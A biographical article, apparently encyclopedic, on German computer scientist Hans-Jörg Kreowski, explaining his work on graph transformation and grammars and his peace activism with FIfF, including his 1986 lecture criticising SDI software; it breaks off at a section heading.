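# Hans-Jörg Kreowski: theoretical computer scientist and peace activist in Bremen

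## Berlin, 1969 to 1982: mathematics and the theory of graph transformation

Hans-Jörg Kreowski, born in 1949, is a German theoretical computer scientist who became a professor at the University of Bremen in 1982. He helped build the mathematical theory of graph transformation, which describes how networks of nodes and edges change under rules. Since the early 1980s he has also campaigned against the military use of computing, mainly through FIfF, the German association of computer professionals for peace and social responsibility. In *Manipulation of Graphs, Algebras and Pictures* (Drewes, Habel and colleagues, 2009), a volume for his sixtieth birthday, his former colleague Klaus-Peter Löhr counted him among the few German computer science professors whose influence reaches beyond the subject in this way.

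Kreowski studied mathematics at the Technische Universität (TU) Berlin from 1969 to 1974, on a scholarship from the Studienstiftung des deutschen Volkes, a national foundation for gifted students. He then joined the university's computer science department as a research assistant. The department was young. Löhr recalls that none of its founders had trained as a computer scientist, since no such degree had existed, and that some research groups hired assistants before they had a professor. Those assistants taught themselves the field, often while lecturing in it.

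Hartmut Ehrig, a mathematician only five years older than Kreowski, supervised his doctorate and co-wrote eleven of the thirteen publications that the birthday volume lists for him up to 1978. The exceptions are a 1977 conference paper and the doctoral thesis.

Ehrig and Kreowski first worked together on automata, abstract machines that move from state to state as they read input. Mathematicians had proved similar theorems for one kind of automaton after another, for instance that every machine has a smallest equivalent. Category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies objects only through the structure-preserving maps between them, allows one proof to cover many kinds. Ehrig, Kreowski and two co-authors published a textbook on this approach in 1974, the year Kreowski graduated. By 1976 he and Ehrig were applying the same approach to graphs.

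### Rules and the double pushout

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, and both may have labels. In the version used below, every edge has a direction, and a label on a loop (an edge from a node to itself) can serve as the node's label. Graph transformation changes a graph step by step, using rules that replace one part with another. Ehrig, Prange and Ehrig (2006) introduce it in *Tutorial on Graph Transformation* as the step from Noam Chomsky's grammars, which rewrite strings of symbols, to grammars that rewrite graphs.

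When a grammar replaces part of a string, the new part goes between the old left and right neighbours. Part of a graph may be connected to the rest of the graph by any number of edges, so a graph grammar must also specify how the replacement connects. Earlier authors added separate embedding instructions for this. In 1973 Ehrig, Michael Pfender and Hans-Jürgen Schneider defined the double-pushout approach, which builds the connection into the rule itself as a third graph. Kreowski was still a student at the time and was not involved in this work.

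A rule consists of a left-hand side L, a right-hand side R and a gluing graph K that is a part of both. L is the pattern to look for, K is what survives, and R is what should be there afterwards. Kreowski, Kuske and Lye, in *A Simple Notion of Parallel Graph Transformation and Its Perspectives*, give an elementary account of how such a rule acts on a graph G, which comes down to four steps:

1. Find a match, that is, a copy of L inside G. The copy may be folded, so that two items of L land on the same item of G, but only if both items belong to K.
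2. Check the dangling condition. If the rule is going to delete a node, it must also delete every edge attached to that node.
3. Delete the match of L, except for the match of K. This leaves an intermediate graph Z.
4. Glue R to Z along K: add whatever R contains beyond K, and attach it to the surviving nodes.

The result is a new graph H. A sequence of such steps is a derivation.

The name of the approach comes from category theory, where a pushout is the general form of gluing. To glue two graphs that both contain K, one merges the two copies of K and adds or merges nothing else. Step 4 does this with Z and R. Step 3 does the reverse, since gluing L to Z along K gives back G, so the approach involves two pushouts. Without the restriction on folding in step 1, gluing L to Z would not give back G.

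The rest of this section uses the following rule as an example. L is an edge labelled a from a node x to a node y. K contains only the nodes x and y. R has x and y, a new node m, and two edges labelled b, one from x to m and one from m to y. Applying the rule replaces an a-edge with a path of two b-edges. The rule deletes no nodes, so it always satisfies the dangling condition.

The reverse rule applies to a path of two b-edges. It deletes both edges and the middle node m, and joins the ends with a single a-edge. If m also has a third edge, labelled c, to a node w, deleting m would leave the c-edge without a starting point, and the result would not be a graph. The double-pushout approach therefore blocks the rule there. Kreowski and his co-authors describe the same effect in a rule for computing shortest paths, which adds a direct edge across a two-edge path and labels it with the sum of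 the two distances. The rule always works if it keeps the middle node, but a variant that deletes this node and its two edges is blocked wherever other edges meet the node.

Blocking a deletion that would leave dangling edges is a design choice. In *Algebraic approach to graph transformation based on single pushout derivations*, Löwe and Ehrig later modified what they call "the Berlin approach" so that one pushout suffices. Their variant deletes the dangling edges along with the node. It covers every double-pushout derivation and some others, but a rule may delete edges that do not appear in it.

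### Three edges, thirteen derivations

The detour rule matches in three places in a triangle with nodes 1, 2 and 3 and a-edges from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 1. Each application adds one node and replaces one a-edge with two b-edges, so three applications produce a ring of six nodes and six b-edges.

One can treat the three edges one at a time in any order, which gives six derivations. Allowing several applications in a single step adds seven more. In one of these, all three applications happen at once. In the other six, two edges are treated together and the third alone, with three choices for the lone edge and two for whether it goes first or last. All thirteen derivations end in the same ring, apart from the names of the new nodes.

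It is not quite obvious that this should work, because the matches overlap. The edge from 1 to 2 and the edge from 2 to 3 share node 2. But the rule keeps its end nodes, so neither application takes away anything that the other needs. This is the general condition. Two rule applications to the same graph, with matches g₁ and g₂, are parallel independent if

g₁(L₁) ∩ g₂(L₂) ⊆ g₁(K₁) ∩ g₂(K₂),

or in words, if everything the two matches have in common is something both rules preserve. Two such applications can follow each other in either order with the same result. Computer scientists call this the (local) Church-Rosser property, after two logicians who proved a similar theorem about simplifying formulas in the 1930s. There is a matching notion for two applications in succession. They are sequentially independent if the second neither uses anything the first created nor deletes anything the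 first relied on, and in that case one can swap them.

Ehrig and Kreowski defined precisely what it means to apply two rules "at once". They combined the rules into one big rule by placing the left-hand sides next to each other without overlap, and doing the same with the gluing graphs and the right-hand sides. For the triangle, the big rule has three separate a-edges on its left, with six end nodes. The match maps these six nodes onto the three corners, which is allowed because all six belong to the gluing graph K. It could not map two of the a-edges onto one edge of the triangle, because the rule deletes them.

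The parallelism theorem connects parallel and sequential rule application. Whatever a parallel rule does in one step, its component rules can do one after the other, in any order. Conversely, independent applications can be merged into a single parallel step. For two rules, the first half holds because the restriction on folding ensures that their matches overlap only in items that both rules keep, so the second match is still intact after the first rule has been applied. The first rule also cannot leave an edge dangling by deleting a node whose last remaining edge only the second rule removes. The second match contains that edge and therefore its end node, so the node would lie in the overlap, where both rules must keep it.

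Finding a match takes the most computation of any step in applying a rule. For patterns of arbitrary size the problem is NP-complete, and every known method can take exponential time. With the theorem, one can search for many small matches separately, check them for independence and combine them, instead of searching for one large pattern.

The ring of six b-edges also shows that, without independence, applying the same rule to the same graph can give different end results. Every node in the ring, including the old corners, is the middle of a two-edge path, so the reverse rule can be applied at any of them. The matches around neighbouring nodes share an edge that both applications would delete. If the rule removes the three nodes that the detours introduced, the original triangle comes back. If it removes one of them and then the old corner on the opposite side of the ring, a square with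 labels a, b, a, b remains, and the process stops because there are no two successive b-edges left.

### Whose theorems, and what the thesis added

Drewes and colleagues, who edited the birthday volume, write that Kreowski and Ehrig developed "the basic theory of the double-pushout approach" in Berlin. The editors had all written papers with Kreowski, and birthday volumes tend not to divide credit precisely. Kreowski himself gives the two of them less credit. *Moving a Derivation Along a Derivation Preserves the Spine in Adhesive Categories* (Kreowski, Lye and Windhorst, 2025) credits the 1973 paper with the approach, Barry Rosen with announcing the result on parallel independent applications in 1975, and Ehrig and Rosen with proving it in 1976. It credits Ehrig and Kreowski with the swapping of sequentially independent steps, also in 1976, the year they introduced the parallel rules. It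 seems fair to say that Ehrig and Kreowski developed much of the basic theory.

Canonical derivations are the part most closely tied to Kreowski alone. Thirteen derivations that differ only in the timing of independent steps are, for most purposes, the same process, so a standard way of writing it is useful. Kreowski moves every rule application to the earliest possible step. In the derivation that treats the triangle's edges one by one, the second application is independent of the first, so it moves into the first step. The third is independent of both, so it moves there too. All three applications now happen together and none can move earlier, so this single step is the canonical derivation. The other twelve derivations lead to the same result.

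The result looks trivial with only one step, so we can add a second rule that turns a b-edge into a c-edge, and apply it once, to one of the b-edges on the detour between 1 and 2. This is possible only after that detour exists, but the other two detours can be made before the relabelling, after it or at the same time. Counting those with simultaneous applications, there are now 31 derivations. The canonical one makes all three detours in the first step and relabels the edge in the second. Corradini and Heckel (2014), in *Canonical Derivations with Negative Application Conditions*, call this pattern "early maximal parallelism". In a canonical derivation, each application after the first step depends on at least one application in the step just before, so it could not have happened sooner.

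In 1977, Kreowski expected canonical derivations to be as important for parsing graphs as leftmost derivations (those that always rewrite the leftmost replaceable symbol) are for parsing strings. Corradini and Heckel instead describe an influence on the theory of concurrent systems, a field concerned with which events cause others and which occur independently.

Corradini and Heckel also found that canonical derivations need not exist when rules carry negative conditions, as practical rules often do. A negative condition is a pattern whose presence forbids the rule. Suppose that rule p₁ may act on a node unless the node has both a loop and an outgoing edge, that p₂ adds a loop, and that p₃ adds an outgoing edge. In the order p₁, p₂, p₃, the first two steps can be swapped. Step p₃ can also be moved to the front, but then p₁ and p₂ can no longer be swapped, because the node would have both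 a loop and an outgoing edge before p₁ was applied. Whether two steps are independent can therefore depend on the order of the steps. They recover canonical derivations for negative conditions whose forbidden pattern cannot be built up in two separate ways like this.

Kreowski took his doctorate in 1978 with the thesis *Manipulationen von Graphmanipulationen*, "manipulations of graph manipulations". The title fits because rules manipulate graphs, and the thesis is about operations on whole derivations. He had already written a report on canonical derivations in 1976 and published them in the conference paper of 1977. Looking back in 2025, Kreowski and colleagues cite a work of his from 1978, in all likelihood the thesis, for a different pair of operations, restriction and extension. Restriction removes parts of the starting graph that no rule ever touches and runs the same derivation on what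 is left. Extension embeds a derivation in a larger graph. If the triangle had a long tail of c-edges at one corner, restriction would cut the tail off and all thirteen derivations would run as before.

### Algebraic specification and the way to Bremen

From 1978 Kreowski also published on algebraic specification, again mostly with Ehrig. An algebraic specification describes a data type by its operations and the equations they obey, for example that adding an item to the top of a stack and then removing the top item gives back the old stack. It leaves open how a program stores the data, so different implementations can be proved correct against the same equations. Much of the Berlin work concerned what it means for one data type to implement another correctly. During the same period, he and Ehrig also applied graph grammars to databases, where it matters which operations can run together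 without interfering with each other.

Löhr, who worked on operating systems in the department, writes in the volume from Drewes and colleagues that the foundations of algebraic specification seemed to him to have little relevance to practical software engineering. After a talk by Joseph Goguen, a pioneer of the method, he could see no more in it than a new wording for a known technique. Kreowski raised the matter himself in a short paper from 1981 titled "Where are the limits of the practical application of formal methods for design specification?"

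The two men agreed on politics, and both were active in the Aktionsgemeinschaft von Demokraten und Sozialisten (roughly, action group of democrats and socialists), one of several political groups among the university's staff. In 1972 the heads of the West German state governments adopted a decree to keep political radicals out of public employment, and in 1975 several TU assistants were denied contract renewals because of doubts about their loyalty to the constitution. In January 1976 many assistants in the department cancelled their classes for a week in protest, in breach of their duties. Löhr writes "we" and names no one, so Kreowski probably took part, but this is not certain. The protest did not help the dismissed colleagues. Those who took part got an entry in their personnel files and sued over it without success.

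Löhr left for Bremen in 1979 to help set up a computer science programme there. Kreowski stayed in Berlin as an assistant professor and in 1982 completed his habilitation, the postdoctoral qualification that German universities traditionally expected of professors. Bremen appointed him professor of theoretical computer science the same year.

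## Research at Bremen since 1982: graph languages, pictures and rule-based models

Löhr had started the computer science programme in Bremen with Wolfgang Coy and Hermann Gehring as part of the mathematics department. Frieder Nake, an early computer artist, joined from electrical engineering. In the birthday volume from Drewes and colleagues, Löhr recalls that Bremen had a bad reputation as a "red" cadre school, but he found colleagues who were open to reform. They built the later years of the degree around projects and gave a lot of attention to the social effects of computing. Kreowski gave a Christmas lecture, which was still popular in 2009.

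In 1985 he was a guest researcher at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center near New York. James Thatcher, Eric Wagner and Jesse Wright of IBM had been publishing with him and Ehrig on algebraic specification since 1980. In 1992 he founded Working Group 1.3, on the foundations of system specification, within the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP), and he chaired it until 1997. IFIP gave him its Outstanding Service Award in 1996 and its Silver Core award in 2001. He co-edited the second and third volumes of the *Handbook of Graph Grammars and Computing by Graph Transformation*, both published in 1999. He has belonged to the Leibniz-Sozietät, a learned society in Berlin, since 2013. The bibliography database dblp lists 50 journal articles and 109 conference papers by him up to 2025.

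The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists sixteen doctoral students of Kreowski. Annegret Habel (1989) and Frank Drewes (1996) each worked with him on graph and picture grammars. He and Till Mossakowski (1996) compared the logical systems behind algebraic specifications, and he and Sabine Kuske (1999) developed graph transformation units. Detlef Plump (1993) wrote with Kreowski and Habel about evaluating expressions stored as graphs. In f(g(0,0), h(g(0,0))), for example, g(0,0) occurs twice, but a graph can store it once, so a program has to evaluate it only once.

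### Grammars that replace edges

A graph language is a set of graphs, usually an infinite one, and a graph grammar describes it with finitely many rules. In the late 1970s Kreowski began to study grammars in which every rule replaces a single labelled edge. Drewes, Kreowski and Habel, in *Hyperedge Replacement Graph Grammars*, a handbook chapter from 1997, credit the idea to Feder and Pavlidis, who introduced it under other names in the early 1970s. Their opening example is a grammar for series-parallel graphs, which describe simple concurrent processes. It starts with one edge labelled S from a node "begin" to a node "end", and it has three rules for replacing an S-edge:

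- **Finish:** put a plain edge in its place.
- **Series:** put two S-edges in its place, one after the other, with a new node between them.
- **Parallel:** put two S-edges in its place, side by side between the same two nodes.

A derivation is complete when no S-edge remains. The series rule is the detour rule from the Berlin examples with S in place of both labels. Making a triangle takes five steps. One applies the parallel rule, then applies the series rule to one of the two edges, and then finishes the three S-edges one at a time.

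As with the detour rule, applications to different edges are always parallel independent, so every S-edge grows into its own subgraph, whatever happens elsewhere in the graph. Computer scientists call such grammars context-free, by analogy with the string grammars that describe most programming languages.

Kreowski (1979), in *A pumping lemma for context-free graph languages*, proved that every sufficiently large graph in a context-free graph language splits into three subgraphs, FIRST, LINK and LAST. For every number N, the language also contains the chain formed by gluing together FIRST, N copies of LINK, and LAST. Because a grammar has only finitely many labels, some labelled edge in a long enough derivation must grow into a subgraph that contains an edge with the same label. LINK is what the derivation builds between these two edges, and one can repeat or omit that part of the derivation.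 Kreowski's proof uses canonical derivations and the embedding of derivations in larger graphs, both subjects of his work in Berlin.

In the series-parallel grammar, one way to build a LINK is to apply the parallel rule, finish one of the two edges, apply the series rule to the other, and finish the first of the two edges this creates. This leaves one S-edge, from the new node to "end", where the next copy of LINK can go. FIRST is just the two original nodes, and LAST is a plain edge. The resulting graphs look like fans, with "end" joined to every node of a growing path.

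| Copies of LINK | Nodes | Edges | Edges in a complete graph with as many nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |

A complete graph has an edge between every two nodes. The lemma implies that no edge replacement grammar generates exactly the complete graphs. If one did, the lemma would apply to any large enough member of its language. Each further copy of that member's LINK would add the same number of edges, d, because gluing merges nodes but never edges. This number cannot be zero, since extra copies would then add nodes without any edges. But a complete graph with n nodes needs n new edges to become the next one. Once a chain is a complete graph with more than d nodes, one more copy of LINK adds too few edges to reach the next complete graph, so the result is not in the language. A grammar can still generate any finite number of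 complete graphs by having a rule for each.

Context-freeness also makes it possible to answer questions about all the graphs in an infinite language at once. In the late 1980s, Habel, Kreowski and Walter Vogler worked out which properties this works for. Suppose we want to know whether the nodes of every series-parallel graph can be coloured with two colours so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour. For the subgraph that grows from an S-edge, only three cases matter: its two ends must differ in colour, they must agree, or no colouring exists. For a plain edge, the ends differ. Two such edges in series give a subgraph whose ends agree. Putting this subgraph in parallel with a plain edge gives a triangle, which has no such colouring. So the answer is no, and a computer can find it by combining the three cases until no new results appear.

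### Hyperedges, strings and pictures

A hyperedge can connect any fixed number of nodes, through what Drewes and colleagues call tentacles. If a hyperedge has k tentacles, the graph that replaces it must have k external nodes, which are glued in order to the nodes at the tentacles. Ordinary edges are the case k = 2. With more tentacles, a single replacement can make a graph grow in several places.

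No context-free string grammar generates exactly the strings abc, aabbcc, aaabbbccc and so on, because it cannot keep three blocks of letters at equal length. Hyperedge replacement can generate them as paths whose edges carry the letters, using a hyperedge with four tentacles. Two tentacles hold the ends of a gap between the a's and the b's, and the other two hold the ends of a gap among the c's. Each replacement adds an a on the left of the first gap, a b on its right and a c in the second gap. The last replacement closes both gaps.

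Even with its extra power, hyperedge replacement cannot generate the set of all complete graphs. Habel and Kreowski proved a pumping lemma for it in 1987, and the same count of edges rules out the complete graphs. Testing whether a given graph belongs to a language is NP-complete for hyperedge replacement, whereas efficient methods exist for context-free string grammars. Fast tests are known only for restricted classes of hyperedge replacement grammars. According to the handbook chapter, researchers outside the Bremen group, including Bauderon, Courcelle and Engelfriet, also studied hyperedge replacement intensively over the same period.

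Habel and Kreowski soon also used hyperedges to generate pictures. In a collage grammar, the replacing object contains geometric shapes, and each replacement moves, scales or distorts it so that its marked points land on the tentacles. For example, a hyperedge may have three tentacles on the corners of a triangle. One rule replaces it with three hyperedges, each on a half-size triangle in one of the corners, and leaves the middle empty. Another rule replaces a hyperedge with a filled triangle. If we apply the first rule everywhere for n rounds and then the second, we get 3ⁿ small triangles that cover (3/4)ⁿ of the original area and approximate the Sierpinski triangle, a well-known fractal. The editors of the birthday volume decorated it with pictures made by collage grammars and connected this research with Kreowski's fondness for the arts.

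### Petri nets as graph grammars

Anne Wilharm and Kreowski connected graph transformation with Petri nets, a standard model of concurrent systems. A Petri net has places that hold tokens and transitions that "fire" by removing tokens from some places and putting new ones on others. A process of the net records which firings used tokens produced by which earlier firings, but not the order of independent firings.

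In 1986 Kreowski and Wilharm showed that Petri net processes correspond to derivation processes in graph grammars. We can represent each token as a node labelled with its place, and each transition as a rule that deletes some nodes and adds others, with an empty gluing graph. If two transitions need the same token, their matches overlap in a node that both rules delete, so they are not parallel independent and only one can fire. If they use different tokens, they can fire in either order or together. The Berlin theory of independent steps thus contains the account of conflict and concurrency in Petri nets as a special case.

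### Graph transformation units

From 1994 Kreowski and Kuske published on the graph transformation unit, which adds to a set of rules the conditions for where a derivation may start, when it may stop and in which order it may use the rules. A unit is a system (I, P, C, T), where I describes the permitted start graphs, P is a finite set of rules, C is a control condition on their order, and T describes the permitted end graphs. For example, the control condition "1!; 2!" means applying rule 1 as long as possible and then rule 2 as long as possible. The meaning of the unit is the set of all pairs (G, H) where I permits G, T permits H, and some derivation from G to H obeys C.

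A unit also defines a yes-or-no question about each start graph, which is whether any successful derivation begins there. If the length of a derivation is at most polynomial in the size of the start graph, and one can check I, C and T efficiently, the question belongs to NP. This is the class of problems for which one can check a proposed solution quickly, even if finding one may be hard.

Kreowski, Kuske and colleagues (2022), in *A Graph-Transformational Approach for Proving the Correctness of Reductions between NP-Problems*, used units to study reductions. A reduction turns every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer, so that a method for the second problem also solves the first. One of their examples starts from the clique problem, which asks whether a graph has k nodes that are all joined to each other. The target is the independent set problem, which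 asks for k nodes with no edges between them. The reduction is a unit with three rules, each of which one applies as long as possible:

1. Add an auxiliary edge between every two nodes.
2. Wherever an auxiliary edge runs alongside an original edge, delete both.
3. Turn the remaining auxiliary edges into ordinary edges.

Suppose nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle and node 4 is joined only to node 3. Rule 1 adds six auxiliary edges, rule 2 removes four pairs of edges, and rule 3 converts the remaining two auxiliary edges, which join node 4 to nodes 1 and 2. After these twelve steps, the graph has edges exactly where it had none before, so the clique formed by nodes 1, 2 and 3 has become an independent set.

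To prove that this always works, we have to show that a successful derivation for either problem gives one for the other. The clique unit keeps k loops on a separate node as a counter and uses up one loop each time it marks a node. Marking a node doesn't affect the edges between nodes, and the reduction doesn't affect the marks, so the steps are independent. We can therefore mark the same k nodes after the reduction as before it. Any two of these nodes had an edge between them in the old graph and have none in the new one, so they form an independent set. For the other direction, we start with an independent set in the new graph and move the marking steps before the reduction.

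Kreowski and colleagues point out that Richard Karp's 1972 paper already contains a correctness proof, and the argument about edges takes one line in ordinary graph theory. They wanted a systematic procedure that also works for less obvious reductions. It worked in several cases, but in 2022 they could not make it work for the reduction from independent set to vertex cover (finding k nodes that touch every edge), or for the one from vertex cover to Hamiltonian cycles (round trips that visit every node once). They also left open whether software could support such proofs.

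### Autonomous units and swarms

From 2005, Kreowski, Kuske, Karsten Hölscher and others adapted these units to logistics, where many vehicles, goods and companies act at the same time. The University of Bremen had a collaborative research centre on "autonomous cooperating logistic processes", and Kreowski co-edited the proceedings of its conferences on dynamics in logistics.

An autonomous unit has its own rules, control condition and goal. Several units form a community and share a graph, the common environment. "Autonomous" means that each unit's control condition determines which of its applicable rules comes next, without a central controller. The designer still fixes the rules, control conditions and goals in advance.

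In a transport network, for instance, the nodes of the environment can be depots and the edges roads. A truck is a unit with rules for loading and for driving along an edge, and a package can be a unit that has to reach a certain depot. The truck may be set to take the nearest load first, and the package to accept the cheapest offer. Neither unit needs a plan for the whole network, but each affects the other's possible matches by changing the graph. Kreowski and Kuske applied communities of this kind to the routing of pickup and delivery vehicles in 2007. They and their co-authors also defined what a community does when its units act one at a time, in parallel or concurrently. The Berlin results on independent steps were a natural basis for these definitions.

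With Larbi Abdenebaoui, they introduced graph-transformational swarms in 2013. A swarm has many members of one or a few kinds that all act simultaneously in each step. The model is inspired by examples such as ant colonies, in which many simple local actions can produce a useful overall result. In 2016 Abdenebaoui and Kreowski applied it to routing automated guided vehicles, the driverless carts that move goods around warehouses and factories.

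### Fusion grammars, reaction systems and moving derivations

Much of Kreowski's later theoretical work is with Aaron Lye, who is also his co-author on military AI. In 2017 they and Kuske introduced fusion grammars, which build large graphs by joining small ones. A fusion grammar starts with small hypergraphs and can copy them as often as necessary. A fusion step removes two hyperedges with complementary labels, such as A and Ā, and merges the nodes they were attached to. For example, copies of a single edge with an A at its first node and an Ā at its second can join into paths of any length, and three copies can form a triangle. The complementary labels resemble the bases that bind the two strands of DNA, and in 2019 the three researchers compared fusion grammars with models of DNA computing.

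The reaction systems that Kreowski has studied with Grzegorz Rozenberg since 2018 are also inspired by biochemistry. A reaction takes place if all its reactants are present and none of its inhibitors are. The next state consists only of what the reactions produce. In graph transformation, by contrast, everything a rule does not delete remains. Kreowski and Rozenberg used the parts of one fixed graph as states and called moving from one part to the next "graph surfing". In 2024 Kreowski and Lye used an extended version to model NP problems.

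In one of his two papers from 2025, Kreowski and colleagues return to the proof method for reductions and study "moving a derivation along a derivation". If two derivations begin with the same graph and their steps are all independent of each other, one can carry out the first derivation at the end of the second, with the same rules in the same order. In the clique example, marking takes three steps and the reduction takes twelve, so moving one along the other takes 3 × 12 = 36 uses of the Church-Rosser property, one for each pair of steps.

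The main theorem is that moving preserves the "spine" of a derivation, which is the derivation restricted to the items of the start graph that it accesses. For the marking steps, these items are the three marked nodes and the counter, but none of the edges between the marked nodes. The spine therefore stays the same even though the reduction replaces all of those edges. In a correctness proof, this guarantees that the moved derivation accesses the same nodes, without a separate argument for each set of rules.

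The authors had proved this for graphs in 2023. The 2025 version covers all adhesive categories that meet two further conditions. In adhesive categories, gluing and intersection behave much as they do for graphs, so the theorem also applies to hypergraphs, for example. Generalizing the proof took some work because it relied on subtracting one set from another, which has no direct counterpart in category theory. The paper also lists the reduction from independent set to vertex cover among those for which suitable units exist, so the method now works in one of the two cases where it failed in 2022. The reduction from vertex cover to Hamiltonian cycles is not on the list.

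The other 2025 paper, by Kreowski and Lye, is *Parallel Rule Application with Doubling Avoidance*. In an ordinary parallel step, if two rule applications each add an edge between the same two nodes, the graph gets two edges there.

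## Peace work in the profession and at the university from 1983

Kreowski had been in Bremen for about a year when the dispute over new nuclear missiles reached German computer science departments. NATO planned to station medium-range missiles in Western Europe from late 1983, and millions of West Germans signed petitions, marched or joined blockades in protest. In March 1983, US President Ronald Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to shoot down nuclear missiles, partly from space. Doctors, teachers and scientists were forming peace groups within their professions, and members of Bremen's department of mathematics and computer science started one in 1983.

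Medium-range missiles can arrive within minutes, so both sides would need automatic systems to detect an attack and help decide on the response. Computer scientists worried that a fault in such a system could start a war. In a 2004 editorial for the journal of FIfF, Kreowski recalls that five professors, three of them computer scientists, filed a constitutional complaint in 1983 against the use of these systems in Europe. The court never accepted it for a decision. The professors had also tried to inform members of the Gesellschaft für Informatik, the German computing society, through an insert in its magazine. Such inserts were a normal way to reach members, but the society's board refused to distribute this one. Some computer scientists saw the refusal as censorship, and Kreowski counts the founding of FIfF among its consequences.

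About 250 people came to FIfF's founding meeting in Bonn. *Das Forum InformatikerInnen für Frieden und gesellschaftliche Verantwortung* (Streibl 2009), by a Bremen lecturer who later sat on FIfF's board, dates the meeting to 2 June 1984. Kreowski's editorial places it in the autumn of that year, but June must be right, since the first newsletter appeared in August. The founders modelled FIfF on an American organisation, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). Two CPSR members, Alan Borning and Joseph Weizenbaum, attended. Weizenbaum had written the early chatbot ELIZA and become a well-known critic of his own field.

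In that first newsletter, Kreowski wrote about the new association under the title "Aufbruch zu einer anderen Informatik" (setting out for a different computer science). FIfF was to investigate and criticise the use of computers in armament and war, inform the public about it, point out alternatives and support regional groups with similar aims. In the longer run, he wanted it to address the social responsibility of computer scientists more broadly, above all where computers destroy jobs or help the state control people.

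### The 1986 lecture

Kreowski's *Informatik und Militär* (2011) reprints a lecture from FIfF's third annual conference, held in Berlin in 1986. The full title means "Computing and the military: together into the abyss". It opens with what Kreowski calls the epilogue, a radio bulletin set on some day between 1995 and 2005. The on-board computers of seven American battle stations in space register an attack. Ten minutes later the US president approves a nuclear strike, and three missiles hit targets in the wider Moscow area. The Soviet Union fires back from submarines before the two governments clear up the mistake over the hotline.

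The White House then explains that technicians had been testing the stations' electrical systems and had switched off part of the power by radio. Because of a design and programming error, the computers registered this as an attack. The president believed the warning because Soviet behaviour in the Middle East had made an attack seem likely. The strike on the Soviet Union has killed 114 technicians and guards, and the Americans have so far counted 317 dead on their side, where the missiles missed by hundreds of miles and exploded in deserts. Months later, a thousand-page report attributes the events to a long chain of unfortunate circumstances and recommends measures to rule out human error in future.

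Kreowski then goes through forty years of military influence on computing. The US Army needed the ENIAC, completed in 1945, to calculate ballistic tables. In the 1950s the SAGE computers controlled an air defence system. He describes software engineering as an answer to the military's trouble with expensive and unreliable programs, and Ada as a programming language intended as a standard for military and commercial use in NATO countries. The Pentagon's programmes of the 1980s for faster chips, better software and artificial intelligence lead up to SDI. The list is selective. Companies had the same trouble with their programs, although software engineering did get its name from a conference that NATO sponsored in 1968.

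His objection to SDI was about software. Estimates at the time were that the system needed ten million lines of code. It would have to register thousands of missile launches, track several times as many warheads, tell them apart from decoys and give the orders to destroy them. Some of the algorithmic problems had no known solution, and nobody knew how to make a program of this size reliable enough.

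Only a rather small part of computer science worked directly for the military, he said. But he did not regard the rest as peaceful, because the armed forces were the richest customer and would buy anything with even a vague prospect of military use. He called the field "zivilitärisch", a blend of the German words for civil and military, and described three ways in which the two sides merge:

- Military projects such as Ada and packet-switched networks, which send data in small separate pieces, come to be seen as general-purpose technology. They gradually lose the military label, and the armed forces gain a larger pool of experts who know them.
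- Each side copies the other's projects. The Americans copied Japan's civil supercomputer programme for military purposes, and EUREKA, a European research programme, looked to Kreowski like a civil imitation of SDI. If a military project fails, the armed forces can buy the civil results.
- Researchers describe their topics in harmless terms, often without mentioning any military connection. His examples include robotics, image processing, reliability, concurrency and modularity. He was fairly sure that the military would be the first to use any breakthrough in them.

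Concurrency was one of his own research topics. The paper on Petri nets with Anne Wilharm appeared in the same year.

Kreowski also explained why he thought warnings about computer errors had so little effect. People accept that cars crash and ships sink, so they don't question an established technology when it fails. Advocates of a new and disputed technology, however, claim that it never fails, and when it causes a disaster they blame human error and bad luck. He cited the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Chernobyl reactor accident, both in 1986.

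At the end he called computing for war irresponsible. He thought it could ultimately be stopped only by removing the economic and social conditions that make war possible. Until then, he wanted computer scientists to start working out the "utopia of a disarmed computer science", whose results would no longer be useful in war.

### SDI and the test of the argument

The Eastport Study Group, a panel that advised the Pentagon's SDI office, had already defended SDI against the point about software in December 1985. It argued that the task looked hopeless mainly because planners had assumed a tightly coordinated system under central control. The panel considered the software feasible if the battle stations worked largely on their own and exchanged little information. Each program could then be simpler, engineers could test small groups of stations and draw conclusions about the whole, and the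 failure of one station would not disable the others.

David Parnas, a leading software engineer, had resigned from the panel in the summer of 1985 because he believed that nobody would ever have good reason to trust such a system. His open letter about it is one of the sources for Kreowski's lecture. The computer artist Frieder Nake told the story in a speech when FIfF gave Parnas its prize in 2001, and FIfF-Kommunikation (2009) reprinted part of the speech. According to Nake, the other advisers recognised that the objections were strong but dismissed them because of the money on offer. However, Nake was on Parnas's side, and the advisers' motives are not evidence of whether loose coordination would have worked.

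It would have helped against faults that spread from one station to the next, but much less against the accident in Kreowski's story, where seven stations raise the alarm because they all contain the same error. Stations with the same design would share that error even if they were independent. In the story, the president, not a computer, launches the missiles, because he believes the alarm. In a real case in November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the American warning system and appeared on the screens as a large Soviet attack. Officers compared it with satellite and radar readings, found no sign of missiles and called off the alert. Errors of the kind Kreowski described do occur, but people can catch them if they have independent data and a few minutes to check it.

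The United States never put a battle station into orbit. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, and two years later the Clinton administration ended SDI, which had cost about 30 billion dollars, and shifted the emphasis to defence against shorter-range missiles. The accident that Kreowski imagined therefore could not happen, so its absence does not show that he was wrong. He was wrong, however, to expect that SDI would become the main task of computer science or at least create a new specialty. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a new missile shield that is again to include interceptors in space.

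Kreowski's point about blame fits Chernobyl, one of his two examples, very well. In 1986 Soviet officials blamed the accident mainly on the operators, and international nuclear safety advisers largely accepted this. In 1992 the advisers revised their report and gave much more weight to the reactor's design. His other example, Challenger, is a poor one, because the presidential commission named a badly designed seal as the cause within five months, along with flawed decisions at NASA.

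Packet-switched networks support the idea of "zivilitärisch" computing and also show its limits. The Pentagon's experimental network grew into the internet and lost its military label, just as Kreowski described. The armed forces benefit from the internet, but so do billions of people who use it for purposes unrelated to war. There is also a tension between his diagnosis and his remedy, because if the military can use nearly every advance in computing, it is hard to see which topics a disarmed computer science could still study. Kreowski raises this question in the lecture but does not answer it.

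### FIfF's board and the turn to surveillance

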